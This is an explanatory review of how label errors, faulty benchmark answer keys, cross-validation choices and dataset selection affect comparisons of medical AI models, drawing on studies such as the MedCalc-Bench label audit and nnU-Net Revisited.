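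Even a unanimous panel can be wrong, because some of these datasets take their diagnoses from biopsies, and an unusual melanoma can look harmless in a photograph. Gröger and colleagues left all the labels unchanged for this reason, and to avoid unfairly favoring models similar to the program that had chosen the suspicious images. They later rescored two skin-cancer models on cleaned datasets, but had removed only duplicates and irrelevant images, so the results don't show how label errors affect the scores.

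### Mistakes and honest disagreement

Labeling an image as pneumonia when its report rules pneumonia out is a mistake that anyone who reads the report can correct. But if two competent radiologists look at a faint shadow and only one of them sees pneumonia, there may be no way to tell from the image who is right.

Audits usually count a label as an error whether it is clearly wrong or the image is hard to interpret. In Rafferty and Rajan's study, the two radiologists disagreed on 20% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and 19% of the CheXpert labels. In most of these cases, one accepted the label while the other saw no abnormality or couldn't make out the finding. Some apparent errors may therefore arise because the image is hard to interpret.

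Fytas and colleagues found that how much experts disagree depends on the condition and on whether they are labelling images or reports. When the two radiologists labelled images, kappa was 0.67 for pleural effusion but only 0.15 for atelectasis. When they labelled reports, it was between 0.80 and 0.94 for the four most common conditions. But consistent labels aren't necessarily correct. The radiologists agreed almost perfectly on which reports mentioned consolidation, yet those labels matched the image labels poorly.

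The senior radiologist attributed many of the disagreements to the missing patient history. "Lung opacity" describes any area that looks denser than it should, while "consolidation" implies a particular cause. A radiologist who knows that the patient has a fever may choose the more specific term. Report labels therefore partly reflect information that isn't in the image, and a benchmark's makers need to decide what they want to test. Image labels are the better reference for testing what a model can detect in the X-ray alone, and report labels for testing whether it reaches the same conclusion as a doctor who knows the patient's history.

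Disagreement also limits how well a human expert can score. Suppose the reference labels for a two-class task come from one expert who is right 90% of the time. An equally good expert who makes independent mistakes will match those labels in only 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that also scores 82% could look worse than a doctor if readers assume the doctor would score 90%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes a similar point about experts' scores on questions with uncertain answers.

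*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports separate scores for skin cases on which a panel of three dermatologists agreed and cases on which they didn't. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three suggestions. In one dataset, dermatologists scored 92% and the AI 82% when the panel was unanimous. When all three panel members disagreed, dermatologists scored 62% and the AI 63%. In the other dataset, the dermatologists' lead fell from 23 to 11 points.

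Unreliable labels would shrink the gap in this way, but difficult cases might shrink it even with perfect labels. Either way, the comparison depends on how many disputed cases the test set contains.

### What extra readers achieve and what they cost

Several readers can correct each other's mistakes. If three readers are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority answer in a two-class task is wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single reader. A true gap of 5 points between two models then shows up as 4.7 points, instead of 4 with a single reader's labels. Calling in the third reader only when the first two disagree gives the same result with fewer readings. They disagree in 18% of cases, so each image takes an average of 2.18 readings instead of 3.

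Readers tend to make mistakes on the same images, so combining their labels removes fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. A blurred X-ray is hard for everyone to read, and a whole panel may misjudge a case if it lacks the patient's history.

*Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023) cites a definition in which the cost of labels depends on their number, quality and level of detail. The ImageNet review by Northcutt and colleagues gives an idea of how much time quality takes, with experts spending an average of 67 seconds on each image and crowd workers 5 seconds. At the experts' pace, reading the 25,596 images in ChestX-ray14's official test set once would take about 476 hours, although medical images may take more or less time than everyday photographs.

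With a fixed budget, more readers per image means fewer images. Suppose a team can pay for 1,500 readings by experts who are right 90% of the time. With one reading per image, it gets 1,500 test cases with 10% wrong labels, which are about as informative for comparing two models as 960 perfectly labelled cases (1,500 × 0.8²). If two experts read each image and a third settles disagreements, the team gets about 690 images, equivalent to about 610 perfectly labelled ones. More images are better here only if the errors are random and new images cost nothing beyond the reading. If one model has learned to reproduce the errors, the measured difference between the models will be biased, and a larger test set will make that estimate more precise without removing the bias.

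Some researchers score models only on images where the experts agree. *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019) had two radiologists reread 565 chest X-rays and treated the existing labels as a third reader. This produced a majority label for each finding and a subset of cases on which the readers agreed. Labels in such a subset are more reliable, but leaving out disputed images may hide differences between models on hard cases.

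Another option is to keep the disagreement in the label. If two of three dermatologists diagnose melanoma, the label can be two thirds instead of a definite yes. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) adapts ranking metrics to such labels, and the adapted metrics give higher scores to models that are less confident about disputed cases. These scores may depend on how the researchers combine the experts' opinions, and few public medical datasets include the individual votes.

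Individual votes also allow a fairer comparison between models and doctors. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses 78 cases that three dermatologists had each diagnosed. It sets aside one dermatologist at a time and builds the reference from the other two, giving their first diagnoses a weight of 1, their second ½ and their third ⅓. The model and the remaining dermatologist give the same number of diagnoses and are scored against the same reference, so an unusual opinion in the reference affects both scores.

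## Wrong answers in medical question benchmarks

In a question benchmark, the reference labels are the answer key, and they contain mistakes just as image labels do. A question may also refer to a photograph that the benchmark doesn't include, or medical advice may have changed since someone wrote the answer.

### Where answer keys come from

Exam questions are easy to turn into a benchmark because they already come with answers. MedMCQA, for example, combines Indian entrance exams from 1991 to 2022 with mock tests by medical professionals. Benchmark compilers can't control how carefully the exam writers worked, and a doctor today may reject the answer to a question from 1991.

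Experts can also write the answer key specially for a benchmark. For HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging a model's replies. Someone must then judge the replies against the key, and in Medmarks, Warner and colleagues used other language models for this kind of grading. They noticed that some of these models had enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer. This helps when the reference is wrong, but it makes the score depend on the judge as well as the key.

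Simple programs generate some answer keys. In the automatically generated part of PubMedQA, a program turns article titles that are statements into questions by putting a word such as "do" or "does" in front. It sets the answer to "no" if the title contains a negation and "yes" otherwise.

To build MedCalc-Bench, Khandekar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to match patient notes to medical calculators and GPT-4 to extract values such as age and blood results from each note. Hand-written code then computed each calculator's score from those values. The team reviewed the test cases by hand, but many errors remained.

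### How a question goes wrong

Warner and colleagues had a practising physician read samples of questions from four benchmarks. They published examples of faulty questions but no error rate, so their review does not show how common such faults are.

In MedQA, the physician found questions that depend on missing material. One asks about a woman's nails and refers to a photograph. Another asks how to treat a man with chest pain, an irregular pulse of 136 and low blood pressure, and refers to his electrocardiogram. A third depends on a study summary. Missing material doesn't always make the answer key useless, since a model might still guess the right treatment for the man with chest pain from his pulse and blood pressure.

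The MedMCQA examples are more garbled. A question about the correct blade angle for cleaning teeth has the answer options "A", "B", "C" and "D" instead of angles. Another, about the concentration of the eye drug tropicamide, has the options 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 without units. A third is about what "blockers" are used for, probably meaning beta-blockers.

One of the PubMedQA examples reads "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?" The wording suggests that this question, like the other three examples, comes from the automatically generated part of the dataset. If so, these faults don't affect the usual PubMedQA score, which uses only the expert-labelled part.

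In CareQA, a benchmark based on healthcare exams, the physician objected to some of the answers. One question asks for the treatment of a diabetic patient with a severe abscess and fever. The answer key's choice, surgical drainage, is correct, but the physician pointed out that the patient should also get antibiotics. A model can still pick the right option in the multiple-choice version, but if it recommends both treatments in an open-ended version, its answer might not match the key.

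Changes in medical guidance can leave a question with two defensible answers. One MedCalc-Bench calculator converts a daily dose of opioids into the equivalent dose of morphine. For methadone doses above 60 mg, US guidance from 2016 used a conversion factor of 12, while the current guidance uses 4.7. For a patient taking 80 mg a day, the result is 960 under the old rule and 376 under the new one. Ye and colleagues note that some US states still publish the old rule, so an official source could support either answer.

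Many MedCalc-Bench questions are ambiguous because they don't specify a time. A patient's note may cover weeks in hospital, and a severity score will differ between admission, the worst day and discharge.

### Auditing MedCalc-Bench

Ye and colleagues checked all 1,047 test labels in the original version of MedCalc-Bench. Because doctors' time was limited, the team used language models to find the most doubtful labels, and doctors reviewed a sample of those.

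The team began by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, each patient note and question, the original label, and an explanation of how that label was derived. The model could search the web for the correct scoring rule. It reviewed every case five times, and the team flagged a label if the model judged it wrong in at least four reviews. The team flagged 279 labels (26.6%), from 40 of the 55 calculators. A doctor on the team picked seven flagged cases from his own specialty and agreed with the model's criticism in all seven.

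The flagged cases show three ways a label can go wrong. GPT-4 sometimes extracted the wrong value. For one patient, it took a haemoglobin level of 17.1 for the level of albumin, a different blood protein, which the note never mentions. The calculation corrects a measure of blood acidity for albumin, and the label came out as

136 − 101 − 5 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75.

No model can calculate the correct value without the albumin level. But a model that makes the same mistake as GPT-4 will answer −2.75 and earn a point, while one that declines to answer earns none.

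Other labels are wrong because of errors in the code. The program for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is, counted one of the scale's components twice. In a third group, the calculator doesn't apply to the patient. One question requires correcting blood sodium for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

In the next phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro recomputed the answers. It saw only the note and the question, so the original label couldn't influence it. It could search the web, run code and answer "unknown". Five copies worked on each case separately. The team accepted a new label if at least four copies agreed, or if three agreed and another gave a very close answer.

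| Result of the recomputation | Test cases |
|---|---|
| New label agrees with the original within the tolerance | 601 |
| New label differs by more than 5% | 220 |
| Note doesn't allow an answer | 66 |
| Copies didn't agree, no new label | 160 |

The 220 and 66 disputed labels total 286, or 27.3% of the test set. The 160 undecided cases are probably harder than average and may contain more errors.

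Finally, three doctors computed the answers to 50 of the disputed cases, with one doctor per case. They agreed with the new label in 37 cases (74%) and with the original in 10 (20%).

### How many of the labels are wrong

The 20% covers only cases that the models had already disputed, so it doesn't measure the overall accuracy of MedCalc-Bench's original labels. It does suggest that some of the 286 disputed labels were right. If the 50 cases the doctors reviewed are typical, about 80% of the disputed labels are wrong, which is 229 labels or 22% of the test set. The true figure could be lower, because the team focused the doctors' review on the largest disagreements, or higher, because this estimate counts no errors among the other 761 cases. The paper's statement that at least 27.3% of the labels are likely wrong is therefore less certain than it sounds.

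The new labels have errors too. The doctors rejected 13 of the 50, and at that rate about 60 of the remaining 236 disputed cases would have a wrong new label, or about 7% of the 887 cases with new labels.

The similar results of the two automated phases, 26.6% and 27.3%, don't show that both flagged the same cases, though Ye and colleagues take some reassurance from the similarity. Both phases also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so if it misinterprets a scoring rule, all its copies may make the same mistake, and a vote among them would not correct it. Labels from one model could also favour related models in a later comparison, much as the original labels could favour models that interpret notes the way GPT-4 does.

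The doctors' answers are the strongest evidence in the audit, but there are only 50. No second doctor checked them, and the three doctors co-wrote the paper. A separate review by clinicians had recommended removing 10.3% of the test cases, which is well below 22%, although removing unsuitable cases is a narrower task than recomputing every label.

### What the wrong labels do to scores

The team tested four leading models from early 2026 on the 887 cases with new labels, letting them search the web and run code. Graded against the original labels, they scored 62.5%, 65.7%, 67.8% and 69.4%. All four scored substantially higher against the new labels, so the original labels had understated their accuracy.

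The original labels are also a poor basis for ranking these four models. Labels are disputed in 32% of the 887 cases. If two models do equally well on the undisputed cases, but one matches the disputed labels 5 percentage points more often, it will lead by 1.6 points overall, which is the gap between the top two models. Since most of the disputed labels seem to be wrong, matching more of them is little evidence that a model is better.

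The top score of 69.4% is also slightly higher than the share of labels that are undisputed (601 of 887, or 67.8%), so that model must have matched at least 14 disputed labels. Those 14 could all be correct. The doctors sided with the original label in a fifth of the disputed cases they saw, and at that rate roughly 57 of the 286 disputed labels would be correct.

Models trained on MedCalc-Bench may learn its errors, because GPT-4 also produced the training labels. To test this, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions, one with the original labels and the other with the new ones. Each copy wrote eight answers per question. Each answer received a reward based almost entirely on whether it matched the label, and training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely.

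Before training, the model agreed with the doctors on 28% of their 50 cases. Late in training, the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9% and the copy trained on the original labels 38.4%, a difference of 13.5 points. The published 95% intervals, about 1.5 points either way, reflect only how much the score varied between saved versions of each copy. The uncertainty from testing on 50 cases is much larger, about 14 points either way for a single score. The two sets of labels also disagree on these cases, so the difference should be smaller on ordinary cases.

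On all 887 cases, the lead was 8.7 points (71.4% against 62.6%, with the lead calculated before rounding). This test counted Gemini's labels as correct, so it favoured the copy that had learned from them. That copy had also learned when to answer "unknown", which the original training labels never rewarded. "Unknown" is the right answer in 7.4% of these cases, so such answers alone could account for much of the lead.

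Two later versions of MedCalc-Bench give a fairer test because their labels come from neither of the label sets compared in the experiment. On those versions, the lead was only 0.2 to 1.9 points, depending on the version and the answer-generation settings. Better training labels probably helped, but by much less than 13.5 points on typical questions.

This matters for published rankings because some researchers train on MedCalc-Bench and others don't. Among the scores that Ye and colleagues collected, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama trained for the task reached 52.0%, while the far larger DeepSeek-R1, without such training, reached 48.1%. Scores on the original test set can't show whether the small model got better at the calculations or learned to match the answer key, including its errors.

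### Several versions under one name

MedCalc-Bench's developers have since released three revised versions, 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025 and MedCalc-Bench-Verified in December. Ye and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the original test cases and annotations changed in version 1.2. The release notes are short and don't explain in detail how the labels were made.

When Anthropic published MedCalc-Bench scores for its Claude models in January 2026, it didn't say which version of the benchmark it had used. Ye and colleagues tested two of the models themselves to find out.

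| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's published scores | 47.9% | 54.4% | 6.5 points |
| Retest on version 1.0 | 50.7% | 62.6% | 11.9 |
| Retest on version 1.2 | 65.3% | 80.5% | 15.2 |

Anthropic's scores are closer to those on version 1.0, so it probably used the original labels. Sonnet beats Haiku on both versions. But Haiku scores higher on version 1.2 than Sonnet does on version 1.0, so a reader who compares scores from two papers could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

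Version 1.2 changed most of the questions as well as the answer key, so its higher scores don't measure the effect of label errors. The new questions may be easier. We would expect a more accurate answer key to widen the gap between models, as happened here, because random label errors shrink it, but the new questions could also have widened it.

### A benchmark with mostly defective answers

*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) has 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients. The questions test whether an AI system can tell a disease the patient has from one that a doctor ruled out, that has since resolved, or that runs in the family. A program generated the reference answers, and a physician who audited them corrected 54.

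In a later audit of 120 questions, Stinard, an emergency physician working alone, judged 56% of the reference answers defective. In eight of the 400 questions, the answer key attributed to the patient a disease that the record listed under family history, which is the kind of error the benchmark is meant to detect.

The benchmark was designed mainly to test a system that finds relevant facts in the records and passes them to a language model. Automatic scoring against the reference answers put the system 39.5 points ahead of the same language model without the records on 362 questions. Two outside physicians also judged answers from both, without knowing which was which. On the 50 questions where the physicians agreed, the system led by 22 points (95% interval 5 to 32).

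The two results come from different questions, so the defective answer key may not explain the whole difference. The automatic scoring also checked only for keywords. Still, the system did better both times, unsurprisingly, since its competitor had no access to the records of the patients it was asked about.

In a harder comparison, against a standard method of searching the records, the system led by 8.8 points, again with keyword scoring against the reference answers. The lead is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but a significance test only accounts for chance, not for reference answers that systematically favour one system. Because more than half of the audited answers had defects, a lead of 8.8 points is much less secure than one of 40.

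### Faulty questions near the top of a ranking

The best models now make so few mistakes on some exam benchmarks that a few flawed questions can decide their ranking. Respan (2026), a company's guide to evaluating clinical AI, lists April 2026 scores of 96.52% for o1, 96.38% for GPT-5.1 and 96.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, apparently on MedQA. On MedQA's 1,273 test questions, o1's lead would be about two questions. Evaluation noise at this level is about ±1 percentage point, so the order of the three would mean little even if the answer key had no errors.

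Suppose 5% of the questions, or 64, are faulty. A model that scores 60% misses about 509 questions, so the faulty ones can account for at most an eighth of its errors. A model that scores 96.5% misses 44, all of which could be faulty.

As with mislabelled images, a worse model can take the lead if it matches more of the faulty answers. If model A is 1 point better than model B on the sound questions, it answers about 12 more of them correctly. B overtakes A if it matches the answer key on 13 more of the 64 faulty questions than A does. If A were 10 points better, it would lead by about 121 sound questions, more than B could make up on the 64 faulty ones. Faulty questions therefore matter little when a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. MedQA still does this, with an average score of 78% across the models that Warner and colleagues tested.

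If a model answered every sound question correctly and never matched the answer key on a faulty one, its score would equal the share of sound questions. To score higher, it has to match the key on some faulty questions. The table shows the minimum number of faulty questions on which a model scoring 96.5% on MedQA must have matched the key, for different assumed shares of faulty questions.

| Assumed share of faulty questions | Faulty questions | Minimum matched at a score of 96.5% | Expected from guessing among four options |
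|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 0 | 6 |
| 5% | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| 7% | 89 | 45 | 22 |
| 10% | 127 | 83 | 32 |

A model with excellent knowledge and a little luck could score 96.5% if 5% of the questions are faulty, but if 7% are faulty, guessing is not a plausible explanation. The model may have worked out answers despite missing pictures, or learned which answers exam writers tend to prefer. It may also have seen the test questions during training, which most benchmarks in the MedCheck survey did too little to prevent. The score alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Questions whose key is plainly wrong provide a better test, because a model that repeatedly picks the same wrong answers as the key has probably seen them before.

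Faulty labels account for many of the best models' errors on image benchmarks. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 103 models on 10,980 everyday images. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the errors were on images whose labels human or AI checkers had flagged as wrong. The rate may be different for medical questions, but there too, improving models make fewer errors on sound questions while the errors caused by faulty ones remain.

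The order of the answer options can also change scores by more than the gaps between leading models. Warner and colleagues ran models three times on M-ARC, a benchmark of 100 unusual medical questions, and shuffled the options in two of the runs. Grok 4's best and worst scores differed by 11 points with shuffling and 2 points without. GPT-5.1's differed by 5 points with shuffling and 3 without. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 questions and a few runs, but a lead of a point or two could depend on the position of the correct option.

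Keeping only the questions that strong models get wrong lowers high benchmark scores, but it can make the answer key much less accurate. If 5% of MedQA's questions were faulty, and a strong model missed 75% of those and 3% of the sound ones, it would miss 48 faulty questions and 36 sound ones. Most questions in a "hard" version made from its mistakes would then be faulty, and the models that best reproduce the key's errors might score highest.

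## Getting a more reliable comparison from limited data

Research groups often can't recruit more patients or pay for more labels, but they can usually compare models more reliably with the cases they have. If a group splits 500 images once, into 400 for training and 100 for testing, it never tests a model on the 400. In repeated cross-validation, it retrains and tests the model on many random splits and averages the scores. With 20 splits of this size, about 99% of the images are used for testing at least once. Each patient's images still have to stay on one side of each split, because averaging doesn't remove leakage.

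### Why more splits help, up to a point

The scores from different splits are correlated because they all come from the same 500 images, so the earlier formula for averaging correlated runs applies again. With σ² for the variance of one split's score and τ for the covariance between two splits' scores, the average over K splits has a variance of

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × τ.

More splits can't bring the variance below τ, since splitting the same data again never adds a new patient.

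A common approximation sets τ to σ² times the share of the data used for testing. Suppose the score from one split has a standard deviation of 4 points (σ² = 16) and each split tests on 20% of the data (τ = 3.2). Averaging the scores from five splits then gives a variance of 3.2 + 2.56 = 5.76, or a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Twenty splits reduce the standard deviation to 2.0 points, and an unlimited number would reduce it to 1.8. By this estimate, there is little reason to use many more than five splits.

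Eve and colleagues found that the approximation overestimates evaluation noise because it assumes that models trained on different splits fail on the same cases. In their experiments, the models' failures only partly overlapped, so testing a newly trained model on the same image still added information about the training method.

### How much precision repeated splitting adds

The team expresses the benefit as a sample gain, which is how many times larger a single split's test set would have to be to give as little evaluation noise as the average over K splits. With 100 test images, a gain of 5 means the average is as precise as one test on 500 images.

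To measure the gain, the team needed to know each trained model's true accuracy. It used PatchCamelyon, a collection of small images from lymph node scans labelled by whether they show cancer, and set aside 244,912 of them to measure this. From another 50,000, it drew 50 datasets of 500 images and split each one 20 times, holding out 100 images for testing each time. The team calculated the error of each test as the difference between the model's accuracy on those 100 images and on the large set. It then averaged these errors over each dataset's splits and measured how much the average varied across the 50 datasets. It did the same with datasets of 1,250 online reviews, for which language models predicted the star rating.

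| Network | Data | Gain, 5 splits | Gain, 20 splits | 95% interval, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Lymph node images | 4.7 | 7.8 | 5.7 to 11.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | Lymph node images | 4.6 | 7.6 | 5.4 to 12.2 |
| WideResNet101-2 | Lymph node images | 5.3 | 11.1 | 7.9 to 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Lymph node images | 5.9 | 8.6 | 5.7 to 13.9 |
| BERT | Reviews | 3.7 | 7.4 | 5.2 to 11.1 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Reviews | 3.6 | 11.1 | 7.9 to 16.7 |
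| Qwen3-0.6B | Reviews | 2.9 | 6.1 | 4.3 to 9.8 |

For WideResNet101-2, 20 splits of 500 images had as little evaluation noise as one test on about 1,110 images. The estimates are rough. Two of the gains after five splits are above 5, which is more than five independent tests would normally give. When the team checked the method on simulated data, intervals from 50 datasets contained the right value about 90% of the time, not 95%, and the estimated gains tended to be 3% to 14% too high. But after 20 splits, even the lower ends of the intervals are at least 4.

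Repeating training runs on one fixed split achieves much less for the same effort. On simulated data with 100 training cases, the gain for a small neural network was 6.7 with 20 new splits and 2.1 with 20 training runs on a single split. For ridge regression, which always produces the same model from the same data, the gain was 3.9 with new splits and 1.0 with repeated runs.

### When to stop splitting

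Eve and colleagues also propose a way to tell after three splits whether more are worth the computing time. For each pair of splits, the researcher takes the cases that were in both test sets and calculates the correlation between the two models' errors on them. The average correlation times the share of data used for testing is the redundancy ω, and the gain is roughly

K / (1 + (K − 1)ω).

With 20% of the data in each test set, ω can't exceed 0.2. If ω is 0.19, going from five splits to 20 raises the expected gain from 2.8 to 4.3. If ω is 0.05, the same increase in splits raises it from 4.2 to 10.3.

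Across 36 combinations of network, training size and metric on PatchCamelyon, redundancy after three splits predicted the order of the gains well (rank correlation −0.90). In a preregistered simulation, no run in the top third for redundancy reached a gain of 8 after 20 splits, but only about a third of the runs with the lowest redundancy reached 7. High redundancy is therefore a good reason to stop adding splits, while low redundancy only suggests that more splits may help. The rule needs a separate error for each case, so it doesn't work for AUROC, which compares pairs of cases. This limits its use in medicine, where AUROC is common.

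### What the sample gain leaves out

A gain of 11 applies to how precisely researchers can measure the models they trained. It overstates how much they learn about the method on new data, and it doesn't mean that the total variance of a published average falls to an eleventh. The calculation subtracts each model's true accuracy, which removes training instability. But all 20 models learn mostly from the same cases, so if those cases happen to be poor training examples, all 20 models and their average will be worse than usual. Eve and colleagues note that this shared effect dominates the covariance between raw scores.

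The team also drew its PatchCamelyon images at random rather than by patient, so the gains may be smaller when each patient contributes many similar images. Repeated splitting does not correct systematic errors in the labels.

### Ranking methods with repeated splits

More precise scores should also give more reliable rankings. Eve and colleagues checked this by comparing the networks' ranking by average accuracy on the large set with their ranking on small datasets. The table shows the results for datasets of 300 images, 60 of them for testing.

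| Better network | Worse network | True gap | Right order, one split | Right order, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | DenseNet121 | 0.9 points | 46% | 82% |
| DenseNet121 | WideResNet101-2 | 2.5 | 62% | 96% |
| MobileNetV2 | WideResNet101-2 | 3.4 | 72% | 100% |

A single split was no better than a coin flip for the smallest gap. The 46% is probably below one half because ties count as failures. The true order of the models also depended on the amount of data. DenseNet121 was better than MobileNetV2 with 24 images for training and validation, but worse with 240. Even a precise comparison on a small dataset therefore doesn't establish which method is better on a large one.

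Significance tests need care here. An ordinary t-test treats the differences from the K splits as independent, so its standard error is s/√K, where s is their standard deviation. That shrinks toward zero as K grows, and with enough splits almost any difference looks significant. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction that allows for the overlap:

SE = s × √(1/K + test cases/training cases)

Suppose one method leads by 1 point on average over 20 splits, the standard deviation of the lead across splits (s) is 2 points, and each split tests on a fifth of the data. The ordinary standard error is 0.45 points, so the lead appears significant. The corrected standard error is 2 × √(0.05 + 0.25) = 1.1 points, which is larger than the lead.

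The corrected test rarely gives false positives, but it misses most real differences. Eve and colleagues applied it to 14 comparisons in which one network was truly better. With 20 splits, it never detected the difference in nine of them and detected it at most 32% of the time in the rest. With 400 or more images for training and validation, the 20-split average ranked WideResNet101-2 below both other networks in all 50 datasets, but the test confirmed this in only 10% to 32% of them. Repeated splitting is therefore a good way to choose between two methods, even though the test often fails to confirm the choice.

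### Where repeated splitting is impractical

Retraining takes little compute when the dataset is small. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, 1,000 times in about nine GPU-hours, or 11 minutes for each run of 20 splits. Training networks to segment 3D scans takes far longer. Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) report in *nnU-Net Revisited* that training the original nnU-Net once takes 9 hours on one GPU, while the slowest network they tested, a version of MedNeXt, takes 233 hours. Training that version on 20 splits of one dataset would take one GPU more than six months, and five splits would take seven weeks.

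Outside researchers can't resplit a benchmark with a hidden test set, such as the Decathlon, because they don't have the test labels. They can cross-validate on the training data and submit to the official test once. The hidden test adds a safeguard to cross-validation because developers can adjust a method to an open dataset until it does well on every split. Isensee and colleagues therefore recommend five-fold cross-validation on datasets not used in development.

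Some later papers have done this, at least partly. In *Primus*, Wald, Roy and colleagues (2025) made their design decisions on one split of each of four datasets, then compared the finished networks on nine. *MedNeXt-v2* (2025) also used single splits for development and kept six other datasets for five-fold cross-validation.

Repeated splitting doesn't help when researchers test language models without retraining them, because there is no training to repeat and every question in the test set already counts toward the score. Asking each question several times averages out the randomness in the replies, but reducing the noise from a limited set of questions requires more questions. Better questions also help, for example ones with corrected answers, but questions that every model gets right add nothing to a comparison.

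### Which datasets can separate methods

Some datasets are poorly suited to comparing methods, however carefully researchers split them. Isensee and colleagues tested 19 segmentation methods on six popular datasets, using the same five-fold cross-validation for all. For each dataset, they divided the standard deviation of the methods' mean Dice scores by the typical standard deviation of one method's score across the five folds. A ratio below 1 means scores vary more between folds than between methods.

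| Dataset | Scans | Spread within a method | Spread between methods | Ratio | Ratio without Auto3DSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal organs) | 30 | 2.4 points | 2.2 points | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| BraTS 2021 (brain tumours) | 1,251 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| LiTS (liver tumours) | 131 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| ACDC (heart) | 200 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| KiTS 2023 (kidney tumours) | 489 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
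| AMOS 2022 (abdominal organs) | 360 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

BTCV is too small and noisy for comparing methods. BraTS has forty times as many scans and little noise, but 18 of the 19 methods score between 89.9 and 91.5 on it, leaving little difference to measure. Isensee and colleagues recommend ACDC, KiTS and AMOS instead.

The last column weakens that recommendation, because a dataset can expose weak methods and still be unable to rank the strong ones. Three of the 19 methods came from Auto3DSeg, a rival framework, and did badly with its default settings. One had a Dice score of 53 on KiTS, where most others scored above 80. Without these three, the ratio for ACDC drops to 1.0. If the three next-weakest methods on AMOS (two versions of SwinUNETR, and nnFormer) are also removed, the ratio calculated from the published scores is about 1.3 for AMOS and 0.7 for KiTS.

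The ratio is also rather strict because it is based on the spread of scores on single folds. Isensee and colleagues compare the methods by their average over the same five folds, so differences in difficulty between folds cancel out. A ratio slightly below 1 therefore doesn't rule out a valid comparison.

*nnU-Net Revisited* found that most newer methods failed to beat the original nnU-Net from 2018. The team also develops nnU-Net and ran most of the competing methods inside it, which may have favored nnU-Net. But an independent group, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2025), found much the same with 2D images. In *U-Bench*, they trained 100 variants of U-Net, the network design behind nnU-Net, on 20 datasets. More than 80% showed no statistically significant improvement over the plain U-Net on test images from the same datasets, and only a handful of datasets had a consistent group of better variants.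 Each variant ran with its published settings on one split per dataset, so some might do better with tuning.

Conclusions about whole families of methods can also become outdated. In 2024, Isensee and colleagues found that transformers, a type of network that had become dominant in language and everyday image tasks, did worse than the older convolutional networks. A year later, Wald and colleagues presented PrimusV2, which was built mainly from transformer components and matched the best convolutional networks.

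The choice of datasets is still a weakness in newer comparisons. *A Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Models* (2026) compared several types of network, trained under identical conditions, on two brain tumour datasets from the BraTS series. SegMamba and its successor performed best overall, but the paper acknowledges that other datasets could produce a different ranking. Identical training conditions make the comparison fair, but the ranking is still unreliable when good methods score nearly the same on the task.

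### What an average over datasets hides

A claim that a method is better in general extends to tasks beyond those in the paper, so the number of datasets matters as well as the number of patients. Isensee and colleagues found that recent papers claiming superior segmentation used a median of three datasets. If two methods are equally good overall, and each is equally likely to win on any one dataset, the new one has a 1 in 8 chance of winning on all three.

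Many papers summarise results across several datasets by ranking the methods on each dataset and averaging the ranks. This prevents one dataset with large differences between methods from deciding the overall result, but it counts a lead of 0.03 points the same as a lead of 2 points. Two versions of nnU-Net in Isensee and colleagues' comparison show this effect.

| Dataset | ResEnc M | ResEnc XL | Lead |
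|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 83.31 | 83.28 | M by 0.03 |
| BraTS | 91.26 | 91.18 | M by 0.08 |
| ACDC | 91.99 | 91.48 | M by 0.51 |
| LiTS | 80.75 | 81.19 | XL by 0.44 |
| AMOS | 88.77 | 89.68 | XL by 0.91 |
| KiTS | 86.79 | 88.67 | XL by 1.88 |

M and XL each win on three of the six datasets, so their average ranks are equal in a direct comparison. But two of M's wins are negligible, while XL has its largest leads on the two datasets with the highest ratios. Averaging the Dice scores puts XL ahead by 0.4 points, most of which comes from KiTS. Either average should be reported alongside the six separate differences, ideally with a confidence interval for each difference.

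### What a comparison needs to report

The way researchers average scores within one dataset can also change which model ranks first. In *MedSegBenchmarker*, Borst, Horn and colleagues (2026) tested 11 networks on three 2D image datasets at two resolutions. They calculated the Dice score from the same predictions in three ways, by pooling all pixels, averaging over images, and averaging over classes. The top network depended on this choice in three of the six combinations of dataset and resolution.

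Suppose one image shows a lesion of 1,000 pixels and another a lesion of 50, and both models outline areas of the right size. Model A correctly marks 950 pixels of the large lesion and 20 of the small one, while model B marks 900 and 35. If we calculate the fraction of lesion pixels marked correctly in each image and average the two, B scores 0.80 and A scores 0.68. If we pool the pixels from both images instead, the ranking reverses, with A at 0.92 and B at 0.89, because the large lesion then counts twenty times as much as the small one.

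Borst and colleagues list what a comparison should record:

- the dataset and its labels
- the split, and whether it keeps patients together
- the preprocessing of the images
- the model and its settings
- the training procedure, and how the researchers chose the final version of each model
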